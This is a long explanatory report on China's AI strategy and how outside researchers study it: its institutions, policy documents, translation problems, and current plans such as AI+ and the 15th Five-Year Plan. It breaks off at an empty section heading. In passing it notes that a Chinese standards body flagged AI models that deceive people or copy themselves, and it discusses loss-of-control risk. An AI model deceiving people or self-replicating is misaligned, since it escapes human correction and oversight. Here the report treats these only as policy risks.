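# China's AI Strategy: How Researchers Assess Its Capabilities, Policies and Views on Safety

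## What is China's AI strategy, and who studies it?

China's AI strategy is the set of plans, regulations, public investments and diplomatic efforts that the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government use to try to make the country a world leader in artificial intelligence (AI) while keeping the technology under political control. No single document contains it. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced the ambition in 2017, and ministries, provinces and private companies have since filled in parts of it. Researchers in the United States, Europe and China measure how good Chinese AI models are, read official texts and work out who decides what. They also ask whether China's leaders and laboratories want to build machines that outperform people, and how worried they are about the dangers.

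*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's faith in technology to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 after Mao's political campaigns had closed schools and persecuted scientists. Deng saw science and technology as the way to advance agriculture, industry and defence. By the early 2020s the economy had grown roughly a hundredfold, and most citizens had seen technical progress in their own housing, transport and health care. Over the same decades the authorities kept strict control of the media, universities and online speech, and allowed no independent political organisation. China's AI policy continues both the faith in technology and the political control.

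### The Party-state

China has separate hierarchies of Communist Party and government bodies, and the Party bodies rank higher. Scholars call the combination the Party-state. Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the state. The Party's Central Committee meets in full session, called a plenum, once or twice a year to set the general direction. The State Council turns that direction into national plans and "opinions" that ministries and provinces must carry out. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handle most AI industrial policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media.

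Ng's 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* showed how these layers fit together for safety. In July 2024 a plenum proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Binding rules, mostly led by the CAC, already required developers of generative AI services to register their models with the government and assess the models' safety themselves. That February, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had issued a technical document listing the risks these assessments should cover. Provinces often try out policies before the central government adopts them nationally. Ng's organisation had found six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or more general AI. These policies mainly aimed to promote development.

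Private companies build many of the best-known models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. This division of labour has a precedent. Bequelin recounts that China's first private computer company, founded by entrepreneurs in 1984, quickly overtook state-led efforts to write software for typing Chinese characters, then won government ministries as early customers.

The Chinese state steers much of its AI development by looser means than direct orders from Xi. In Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, an interview with the scholar Daniela Stockmann, the host Justin Hendrix called the command-and-control picture of China simplistic and raised the idea that it gives the state too much credit. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America attended the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai, in July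 2026. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina, a Stanford University translation project, Sacks described officials on stage using careful language that companies would have to interpret for themselves and might gain from following.

### Turning points since 2017

- July 2017: the State Council publishes the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets 2030 as the date for world leadership.
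- July 2023: the CAC and six other agencies issue rules on generative AI, three months after circulating a draft.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, releases DeepSeek-R1, a free-to-download model close in performance to the leading American ones.
- August 2025: the State Council launches AI+, an initiative to spread AI through industry, science, services and government.
- March 2026: the national legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.
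- July 2026: Xi Jinping appears at WAIC in person for the first time.

Xi Jinping's appearance at the World AI Conference in July 2026 counts as a turning point because he had never attended before. Liu (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping to attend World AI Conference for first time* that Xi sent only a letter to the first conference in 2018, and that Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 and 2025 meetings. At the 2026 conference, China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body based in Shanghai.

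### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so two people who both believe that a company is "pursuing AGI" may mean different things by it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next systems better, which then do the same. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), an article based on interviews with a dozen specialists, reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on a version of this they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

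Loss of control, or *shikong* (失控) in Chinese, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official Chinese texts have for years used a related word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), which readers can easily mistake for the same idea. Rebecca Arcesati, who works on Chinese technology at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

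The word *anquan* (安全) causes similar trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) defines AI safety as protection against broad harm from AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. It translates the word as "safety/security" where the Chinese text is ambiguous. When a less careful translation uses "AI safety", readers cannot assume that the Chinese official was thinking about AI escaping human control.

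A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability in the world at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. In the spring of 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 among the frontier systems and placed only the older GPT-3 below them, but all three are far behind the models of 2026. The capability lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level of performance and another's reaching it. A country can lag at the frontier and still do well at diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy.

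Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. It is China's best-known weakness because the United States restricts the export of advanced chips. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how a model responds. Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. American businesses use these models. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). A company that later discovers a danger in its open-weight model cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

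### Who does the research

Early English-language debate about Chinese AI policy drew on too few Chinese texts. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative said in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that such discussions "frequently take place in a vacuum", and in 2018 it gave DigiChina $250,000 to help address this. DigiChina has published translations and commentary since 2017, and the Ford Foundation is now its main funder. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, as the institute's *In Their Own Words* acknowledges, so academics and military analysts often work from the same English wording.

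Jeffrey Ding wrote one of the first full studies of China's AI strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, for GovAI, a research group on AI governance that was then at Oxford. The 2018 report compared the new plan with earlier Chinese science plans and built an index for comparing countries' potential in AI. Ding now teaches at George Washington University and writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translations that depends on subscriptions and lets readers vote on what he translates. For the issue titled *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, readers chose a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, over an article about people who resist AI, which Ding had hoped they would pick. Even when the translations are accurate, this way of choosing texts can skew the picture towards what policy-minded foreigners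 already want to know.

Much of the remaining English-language work comes from Washington. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates Chinese documents and analyses data on patents, talent and military purchasing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studies people as well as texts. In a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan as the people who had pushed AI safety forward. This kind of work needs contacts inside China, who have their own interests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) draws on conversations at the conference, where several people argued that American chip restrictions undermine safety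 by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing. They may be right, but they would also benefit if Washington lifted the restrictions.

Other Washington bodies start from national security. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to report on how economic ties with China affect American security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an independent think tank that publishes its donors' names, but the first chapter of its *Red Lines* (2026) is titled "How China's Advanced AI Threatens U.S. National Security". Researchers who start from national security can still measure Chinese models accurately, but their starting point determines which evidence they look for.

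Closeness to the US government can also limit access to Chinese companies. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to Congress in July 2026, which had arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using an American company's models.

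In March 2021 China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS (MERICS, 2021). The institute depends on European public and philanthropic money. According to MERICS's *Governance*, a German foundation, Stiftung Mercator, supplied 52.6 percent of its funding in 2024, and the German government decided that year to add €500,000 annually. MERICS advises the German government and parliament, and its rules bar funders from influencing findings. The sanctions probably make its researchers rely more on published texts, which contain little detail about Chinese leaders. Arcesati observed that Xi's most substantial remarks on AI before July 2026 came from closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries.

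Concordia AI is based in Beijing, which gives it access that few of the others have. It describes itself as a social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance, and it holds its own safety forum at WAIC. Ng, who works there, also belongs to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues (2026). Zhou, Ng and Tse disclosed in their 2024 report that Concordia takes no government funding, advises on policy in China, and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Concordia exists to promote international cooperation on safety, and it has to stay on workable terms with the authorities where it operates. All this gives readers reason to expect a flattering account of Chinese safety work.

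Its publications are less flattering than that. The 2024 report found that Chinese industry associations cared mainly about content and data security and paid little attention to the dangers of the most advanced models. A May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter read "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates", referring to the models it tests. The Asia Society researchers, who have no comparable stake, similarly found that regulators worry first about information security and politically sensitive content. Concordia AI has an incentive to play down such findings, so its broad agreement with outside researchers makes them more trustworthy than either account would be alone.

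### Why it matters to AI governance

Many Americans who work on AI accept some version of an argument that Thompson sets out: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Thompson adds that people in the industry often admit they are not experts on China before making this argument.

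In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying it would make the United States lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese experts cited in the article said that both American camps want to contain China.

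The argument depends on claims about China that researchers can check, at least in part. Whether America could slow down alone depends on how far China's capabilities lag, since a country that is a year ahead could give up three months and still lead. It also depends on how harmful falling behind would be. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, meaning that both sides might gain if both slowed but each fears slowing alone. However, Sheehan doubts that the first country to build a superhuman AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the other, and says that specialists in nuclear security find that idea hard to accept.

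The claim that China will not slow down is a forecast, and no document can settle in advance how Beijing would respond to a firm offer of a mutual slowdown. Other facts still bear on it, such as whether Chinese laboratories are really trying to build AGI and whether the leadership regards loss of control as a danger to China itself. Maxwell reports that when a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and met other technology companies in October 2026, Ng found them especially interested in whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

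Chinese AI experts differ on safety. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, rejects the claim that China does not care about safety and calls the reasoning built on it flawed. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post story, reports that Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Tse runs Concordia AI and Gao sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, but neither of them decides that strategy.

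## How do researchers read a Chinese policy document?

Researchers who work with Chinese texts first establish what kind of text they have, because English-language news often presents both government plans and individuals' remarks as the view of "China". Ministries and provinces have to act on a plan published by the State Council, whereas Gao Wen was speaking as a laboratory director who advises the government when he said in December 2026 that development is paramount. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg give students a checklist: the document's type, issuing institution, signatures and date, document number, effective date, content, and any later documents that refer to it. Specialists on AI policy also ask which ministry has to act, what changed since the last version, and whether funding and local policies followed.

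### Rank and legal force

A Chinese policy document has a legal rank and a political rank, and the two do not always match. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of central government documents, describes the legal ranking. Laws from the National People's Congress, the legislature, carry the most authority. Administrative regulations, usually from the State Council, come next, followed by the rules of individual ministries.

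Party documents are not laws, but politically they rank above all of these. Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* calls the general secretary's report to each Party congress arguably the most important Party document. Congresses meet only every five years. In between, Ng looks to plenum resolutions and the official study materials that explain them. Xi co-edited the materials for the July 2024 plenum, which listed AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

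Even a plenum resolution usually records a decision that a smaller group has already made. In *Statement for the Record*, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the researcher Alex He (2022) explains that the most powerful Politburo members settle the important questions beforehand. The table below ranks the main types of text roughly by political weight.

| Type of text | Who issues it | Force |
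|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and plenum resolutions | The Party's central leadership | Set the direction for Party and government; not law |
| National laws | National People's Congress | Legally binding |
| State Council regulations, plans and "opinions" | State Council, sometimes jointly with Party bodies | Regulations are legally binding; ministries and provinces must carry out plans and opinions |
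| Ministry rules | CAC, MIIT and other agencies | Binding within the agency's field |
| Standards and frameworks | TC260 and similar committees | Mostly voluntary on paper |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT and other institutes | None; may show what a ministry is considering |
| Signed essays | Officials and scholars | None; weight depends on who signs and where the essay appears |
| State-media commentary | Newspapers such as Global Times | None; shows which arguments the authorities are content to publicise |
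| Scholars' draft laws | Universities and academies | None; may supply ideas or wording |

Readers easily overrate low-ranking texts. In June 2023, the government announced plans for a national AI law, and two groups of scholars then wrote their own drafts. Ng noted that both drafts set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and included exemptions for open-source AI. A senior official of the legislature later suggested that existing rules and local trials should come first, so readers who had taken the drafts as a preview of the law would have expected it too soon.

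Standards are harder to classify as binding or voluntary. Ng describes them as voluntary, but Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out in 2025 that a model must meet the CAC's standards to complete its compulsory registration. Companies that want to offer a chatbot in China therefore have little choice but to follow them.

### Wording and follow-through

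The verbs in a document indicate how hard the central government is pushing. Sun and colleagues sort instructions to officials into five kinds. Some forbid an action, such as diverting subsidy funds. Some authorise one, and others apply pressure by tying officials' evaluations to a target. A fourth kind leaves the method open, for example by telling officials to promote a technology through experiments suited to local conditions. A fifth leaves even the aim unclear, for example by referring a matter to "relevant departments". "Explore", a frequent verb in AI plans, is weak. It allows officials to run trials but doesn't require anyone to deliver a result by a certain date.

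Researchers also ask who has to carry out the policy, since the body named on the cover is only part of the answer. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, much policy takes shape in central commissions and leading groups. Xi typically chairs these, but the leaders of their general offices often make the day-to-day decisions. Provincial and city governments then play a critical part in implementation.

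Researchers often learn more from comparing a policy text with earlier ones than from reading it alone. In February 2024 TC260 advised AI providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. The draft national standard that followed in May did not specify such risks. Later that year TC260 discussed them at length in a separate framework. Ng, who traced this sequence, could not yet say how much of the framework would be included in the final standard. Someone who read only one of the three texts could have concluded that Chinese standard-setters were worried about these risks or that they had ignored them, depending on the text.

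Counting words is a cruder way to compare versions. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. Some increase was inevitable, since the earlier plan predates ChatGPT. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, tracked a single idea. The 2021 plan contained one call to strengthen the role of companies in innovation, while the new plan gives the subject a whole chapter. Murphy took this as a tacit admission that the problem had got worse. The government can therefore repeat a goal in its plans because earlier efforts failed, as well as because it is committed to the goal.

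A policy's predecessor can be hard to find. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) notes that officials often bury industrial policies under slogans such as "bridging short boards", and that many schemes extend or cross-reference earlier ones. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some of these policies.

Finally, researchers check whether anyone spent money or changed a rule. "Signals only matter if someone acts on them," Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management wrote in the same DigiChina forum. The new five-year plan promises more government purchasing of domestic technology, but a supplier can learn far more from a finance ministry proposal that Sun cites, which would give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when agencies compare bids. Sun also cites extra incentives from provinces and cities.

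### Translations that change the conclusion

Translators usually have to choose between "safety" and "security" when translating *anquan*, which can mean either. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council's AI plan uses "safe, reliable, and controllable" to describe development in one passage and refers to an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" in another. A search for "safety" in the English text will therefore miss some of the plan's references to *anquan*.

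Researchers also disagree about what Chinese companies mean by the word. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version rendered as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity between the pledge and foreign developers' thinking about catastrophic risks. Colville objected that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the CAC's standards for generative AI, which list 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Singer and Colville rely on different documents and may both be right, since a company can worry about catastrophic misuse while its regulator makes it test for forbidden political content.

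Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to settle the meaning of *anquan* by measuring which terms tend to occur within 15 words of one another in official AI texts from China, the United States and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. *Anquan* had more connections than any other term in the Chinese texts, and the closest term to it was "stability", followed by "testing". The closest term to "safety" was "robustness" in the American texts and "health" in the European ones. Guo and Zhang had expected "society" to appear close to *anquan*, but it is not among the five closest terms. Labelling and generated content are so prominent in the Chinese results that the finding probably reflects the language of content regulation more than Chinese thinking about AI in general.

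The term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is ambiguous. It is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose". In DigiChina's forum, two specialists translated the same phrase of the 15th Five-Year Plan differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that the plan supports exploring "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, preferred "general-purpose AI" and argued that the Chinese term refers to the range of uses, whereas American definitions stress humanlike intelligence. Both translations fit the dictionary meaning, so the surrounding words are more helpful. The planners wrote only of exploring pathways, which is a modest commitment under either translation.

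A third term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), can mean "intelligence explosion" or "burst of intelligence". *Baofa* describes volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of disease, but business writers also use it for a boom. English accounts of a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, use "intelligence explosion", which in English has the narrow technical meaning of runaway recursive self-improvement. To tell whether a Chinese author means this, a reader has to check whether the text describes machines improving machines or just rapid progress.

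### A worked example: the 2017 plan

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) went out as Document No. 35 of that year, with a notice ordering all provincial governments and ministries to implement it carefully. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), an entry in an online collection of Chinese laws, classes it as "government policy". Officials had to act on the plan, but it contained no rule that a company could break. It set goals for three dates:

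| Date | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

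The State Council also wanted the first ethical norms by 2020, the first AI laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030.

Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report for GovAI showed that the meaning of the yuan figures depends heavily on definitions. Some English accounts called them targets for "market size", but Ding translated the term as "gross output", which includes sales to other industries as well as to final users. He also found the line between "core" and "related" industries unclear. A market research firm had estimated the core industry at around 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years, though Ding cautioned that the State Council might have started from a different estimate. The targets for related industries are a particularly weak test of progress, since officials can meet them partly by counting more companies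 as AI businesses.

Foreign readers focused on the ambition of the State Council's AI plan. Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), a Bloomberg story, appeared within days and reported that the shares of one Chinese technology company had risen by as much as 9.3 percent. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* described the target as making China "the dominant global player" by 2030. The State Council's own phrase was milder and did not mention dominance. DigiChina's translators translated it as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but "a major AI innovation center" is also possible, because the adjective *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "major" and Chinese has no articles. China's ambition was still real, since the goal of world-leading technology by 2030 does not depend on that adjective.

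The plan soon became known as the start of a race that Beijing would run from the centre. Ding's report lists both claims, that the plan was the start and that Beijing would run the race centrally, among the myths it sets out to correct. National planning for AI had begun earlier. In 2016, a State Council plan for emerging industries placed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In May of that year, four agencies issued a plan to implement a 2015 State Council document, translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. In February 2017, AI joined a list of heavily funded national science projects. Much of the 2017 plan's approach, including its emphasis on home-grown innovation, dated back to a 2006 science plan.

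Local governments and companies had not waited for orders either. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the State Council published its plan. The plan made "market-dominant" development one of its four basic principles and let companies choose their technical direction. Ding concluded that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were each pursuing their own interests under central guidance.

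A reader who stopped at the State Council's 2017 plan would have missed both the rivalry between ministries and the more testable targets that followed. The 2016 plan had made four agencies responsible for AI: the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2017 the State Council put the implementation office inside the science ministry, and Ding noted that the plan did not mention the other three. When the office opened four months later, 15 agencies belonged to it, including the NDRC. In December MIIT issued its own three-year plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as one of several texts that add detail to the State Council's more general document, with concrete measures of progress up to 2020.

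The plan's translators disagreed about what it meant. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) presents three commentaries. Rogier Creemers of Leiden thought the plan was "not a moonshot", because the moon landing had one clear objective and the plan was more like a wish list for Santa. Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of a declining science ministry that wanted to stay relevant, and expected China's success to depend more on private companies than on government planners. Elsa Kania took the plan's competitive aims more seriously. She pointed to its detailed research agenda, funding and planned military uses, and thought China might overtake the United States.

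Ding's corrections do not refute Kania. He found that Chinese experts followed American AI strategy closely, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that China saw AI partly as a contest between the two countries. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a human Go champion in 2016, two professors who had advised on the plan compared the victory to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. But Ding's evidence does rule out the idea that the contest began with one document or that one office was directing it. His index of AI potential also led him to doubt that China was ahead.

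### Studies that code thousands of documents

A close reading of one plan cannot show whether it is typical, so several groups have used language models to classify Chinese policy documents in bulk. Sun and colleagues collected 337,038 central documents from 1949 to 2023 and divided them into about 3.3 million paragraphs. Three specialists labelled some 6,000 paragraphs by hand, using the five kinds of instruction, and a model trained on their labels classified the rest. The flexible kind made up about nine-tenths of the instructions in digital transformation and in science and technology, but was much less common in water management, where the centre sets firm targets and procedures. Most of the model's errors were confusions between "flexible" and "ambiguous", so some of the apparent encouragement to experiment may be vagueness, though in either case few of these instructions resemble detailed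 orders from Beijing.

Fang, Li and Lu, in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, a 2025 working paper, identified 2013 as a turning point, after which central policies became broader and stronger and local governments complied with them more. They drew on three million central and local documents from 2000 to 2022, a sample they describe in VoxChina's *Decoding China’s Industrial Policies*. Their result can be reconciled with the previous finding if the centre increasingly decides which industries to favour while leaving the methods to local officials. Local freedom also has drawbacks. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that cities often copy one another's policies, and that companies in the copying cities have lower revenues, profits and productivity.

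Only one of these projects examines AI policy separately. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) paired earlier and later policy texts and used a model to classify whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier policy. Of about 66,000 pairs of AI-related texts from 1980 to 2024, the model classified more than nine in ten as unrelated. Among the pairs from the Xi era, it found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. Changes of any kind made up 9.7 percent of pairs at the national level but only 1.6 percent in the provinces, which mostly continued existing policy. Two north-eastern provinces that changed very little, Jilin and Heilongjiang, supplied over a third of the provincial pairs, but without them the provincial figure would still be only a little over 2 percent.

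These figures do not show whether control is tightening, although Chang and colleagues present them as evidence against the common Western picture of ever tighter control. They count a later text as an "expansion" if it broadens coverage, adds resources, imposes more obligations or makes a policy stricter, and as a "restriction" if it relaxes obligations. The 1,147 expansions therefore show the state doing more about AI, and could include both new subsidies and new controls on chatbots. The labels are also uncertain. Two trained coders reached an agreement of 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model did about as well. In the 20 cases where both coders saw a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, they chose the same label only seven times.

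### Secret policy, enforcement and sincerity

All of this work depends on what the Party-state publishes. Chang and colleagues leave out classified documents and internal Party material. Sun and colleagues warn that even older records are incomplete, because many documents from the Cultural Revolution remain closed or exist only on paper. If a subject is missing from the public record, the government may have no policy on it or may be keeping its policy secret, and counting more public documents will not show which.

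Researchers can also look for evidence of enforcement outside the policy documents. In 2025, Colville tested the CAC's standards by asking three approved Chinese models for programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat this subject as a threat to national unity. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. This was only one question, but the answers suggest that the rules affect the models' output and that companies apply them unevenly.

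Sincerity is the hardest thing to judge, partly because the people who sign a text seldom write it. In *Zhao Shukai*, Zhao looks back on four decades among the anonymous drafters of rural policy and compares the work to dancing in shackles. Creemers believed that several passages of the 2017 plan were included to placate officials whose agreement the drafters needed. A sentence about safety or world leadership may express a leader's conviction, or it may be there to win one ministry's consent. Creemers also warned against dismissing such plans as paperwork, since officials use political capital to draft them and considerable resources to carry them out.

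## What do the current national plans aim to do with AI?

The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 set most of China's current national policy on AI. They put more weight on getting factories, schools, hospitals and households to use AI than the State Council's 2017 plan did, which concentrated on research and on building an AI industry.

### The AI+ opinions

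The government first announced AI+ in its 2024 work report, but Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis by a consultancy, notes that officials gave no full account of it until the opinions came out. The State Council named six fields. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), an English translation, shows how much each one covers:

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
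|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, shared datasets, AI in quantum and 6G research |
| Industry | AI in factory design and production, farm robots, AI agents in finance and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, smart home devices, companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, elder care |
| Governance | Government paperwork, disaster warning, public security, control of online information |
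| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

A list this broad sets few priorities. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, notes that the science section covers both large scientific models and the use of AI in philosophy, and that the sections on data, computing power and talent largely repeat existing policy. The wording of the governance section understates how intrusive its aims are. High-tech "social governance" in China generally means pervasive surveillance, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

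The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, cars and robots. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

The State Council did not explain what these percentages are a share of, and interpretations differ. Lin (2025), *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, took the 2027 target to mean adoption within the six fields. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* took it to mean 70 percent of the population, or nearly a billion people. The title of Singer (2025), *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes the 2030 target as a share of the economy, and the rest of the headline predicts that the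 effort won't work. How hard the targets are to meet depends heavily on the interpretation. Most Chinese adults could own a phone with an AI assistant by 2027 just by replacing their old ones, whereas getting 70 percent of companies to use agents would be much harder.

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the numbers as aspirations that guide the efforts of officials and companies. Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, repeats the national 90 percent target for 2030 in its own AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026). The plan also sets a local goal of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan, which should be easier to measure.

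The State Council addressed the opinions to every provincial government and ministry and put the NDRC in charge of coordination. It told them all to adapt the work to local conditions but did not divide the 70 and 90 percent targets among them, so no ministry or province has a specific share to meet.

Ministries then wrote plans for their own fields, some with numerical targets. CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* translates the energy plan from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration, and CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) contains the Ministry of Education's plan of April 2026. In manufacturing, several agencies promised to select 1,000 companies as examples for others, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. MIIT's October 2026 plan for the software industry calls for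 more than 20,000 large software companies to have AI development platforms by 2028, and for 100 flagship agent applications by the same year, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's first five-year plans, from 1953, set quotas for steel and cattle. MERICS describes modern plans as a strategic guide that helps the Party leadership coordinate people across a vast economy. EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists 20 headline indicators for 2030, none of which measures AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. The planners labelled that indicator "anticipatory" and reserved the label "binding" for matters such as grain, energy,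 pollution and schooling.

The planners also want labour productivity to grow faster than GDP. This is a weak test of AI's effect, because output per worker grows faster than total output whenever the number of workers falls. A better test would be total factor productivity, the part of growth that does not come from additional labour or capital. They expect it to "rise steadily" but give no figure.

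In science, the planners call for large models, automated research platforms and shared datasets, and want researchers to combine AI with work on new materials, energy and the life sciences. They count embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines, among the "industries of the future", alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The government will coordinate training environments for robots and push humanoid robots towards commercial sale. It wants embodied AI used in dangerous jobs and in sectors short of workers.

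The planners want clusters of data centres at national hubs, near sources of green electricity, and a nationwide system that sends computing work to wherever there is spare capacity. They will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters. They also call for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and a few other technologies, and for high-performance AI chips with Chinese software to run on them. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Triolo notes that the planners focus less on any single chip performance target than on a whole domestic system of processors, software and data. The United States introduced its broad export controls on chips after China had drafted the previous plan.

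The planners pair this expansion with stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments and rules on who owns what AI produces.

### Money, vouchers and trial sites

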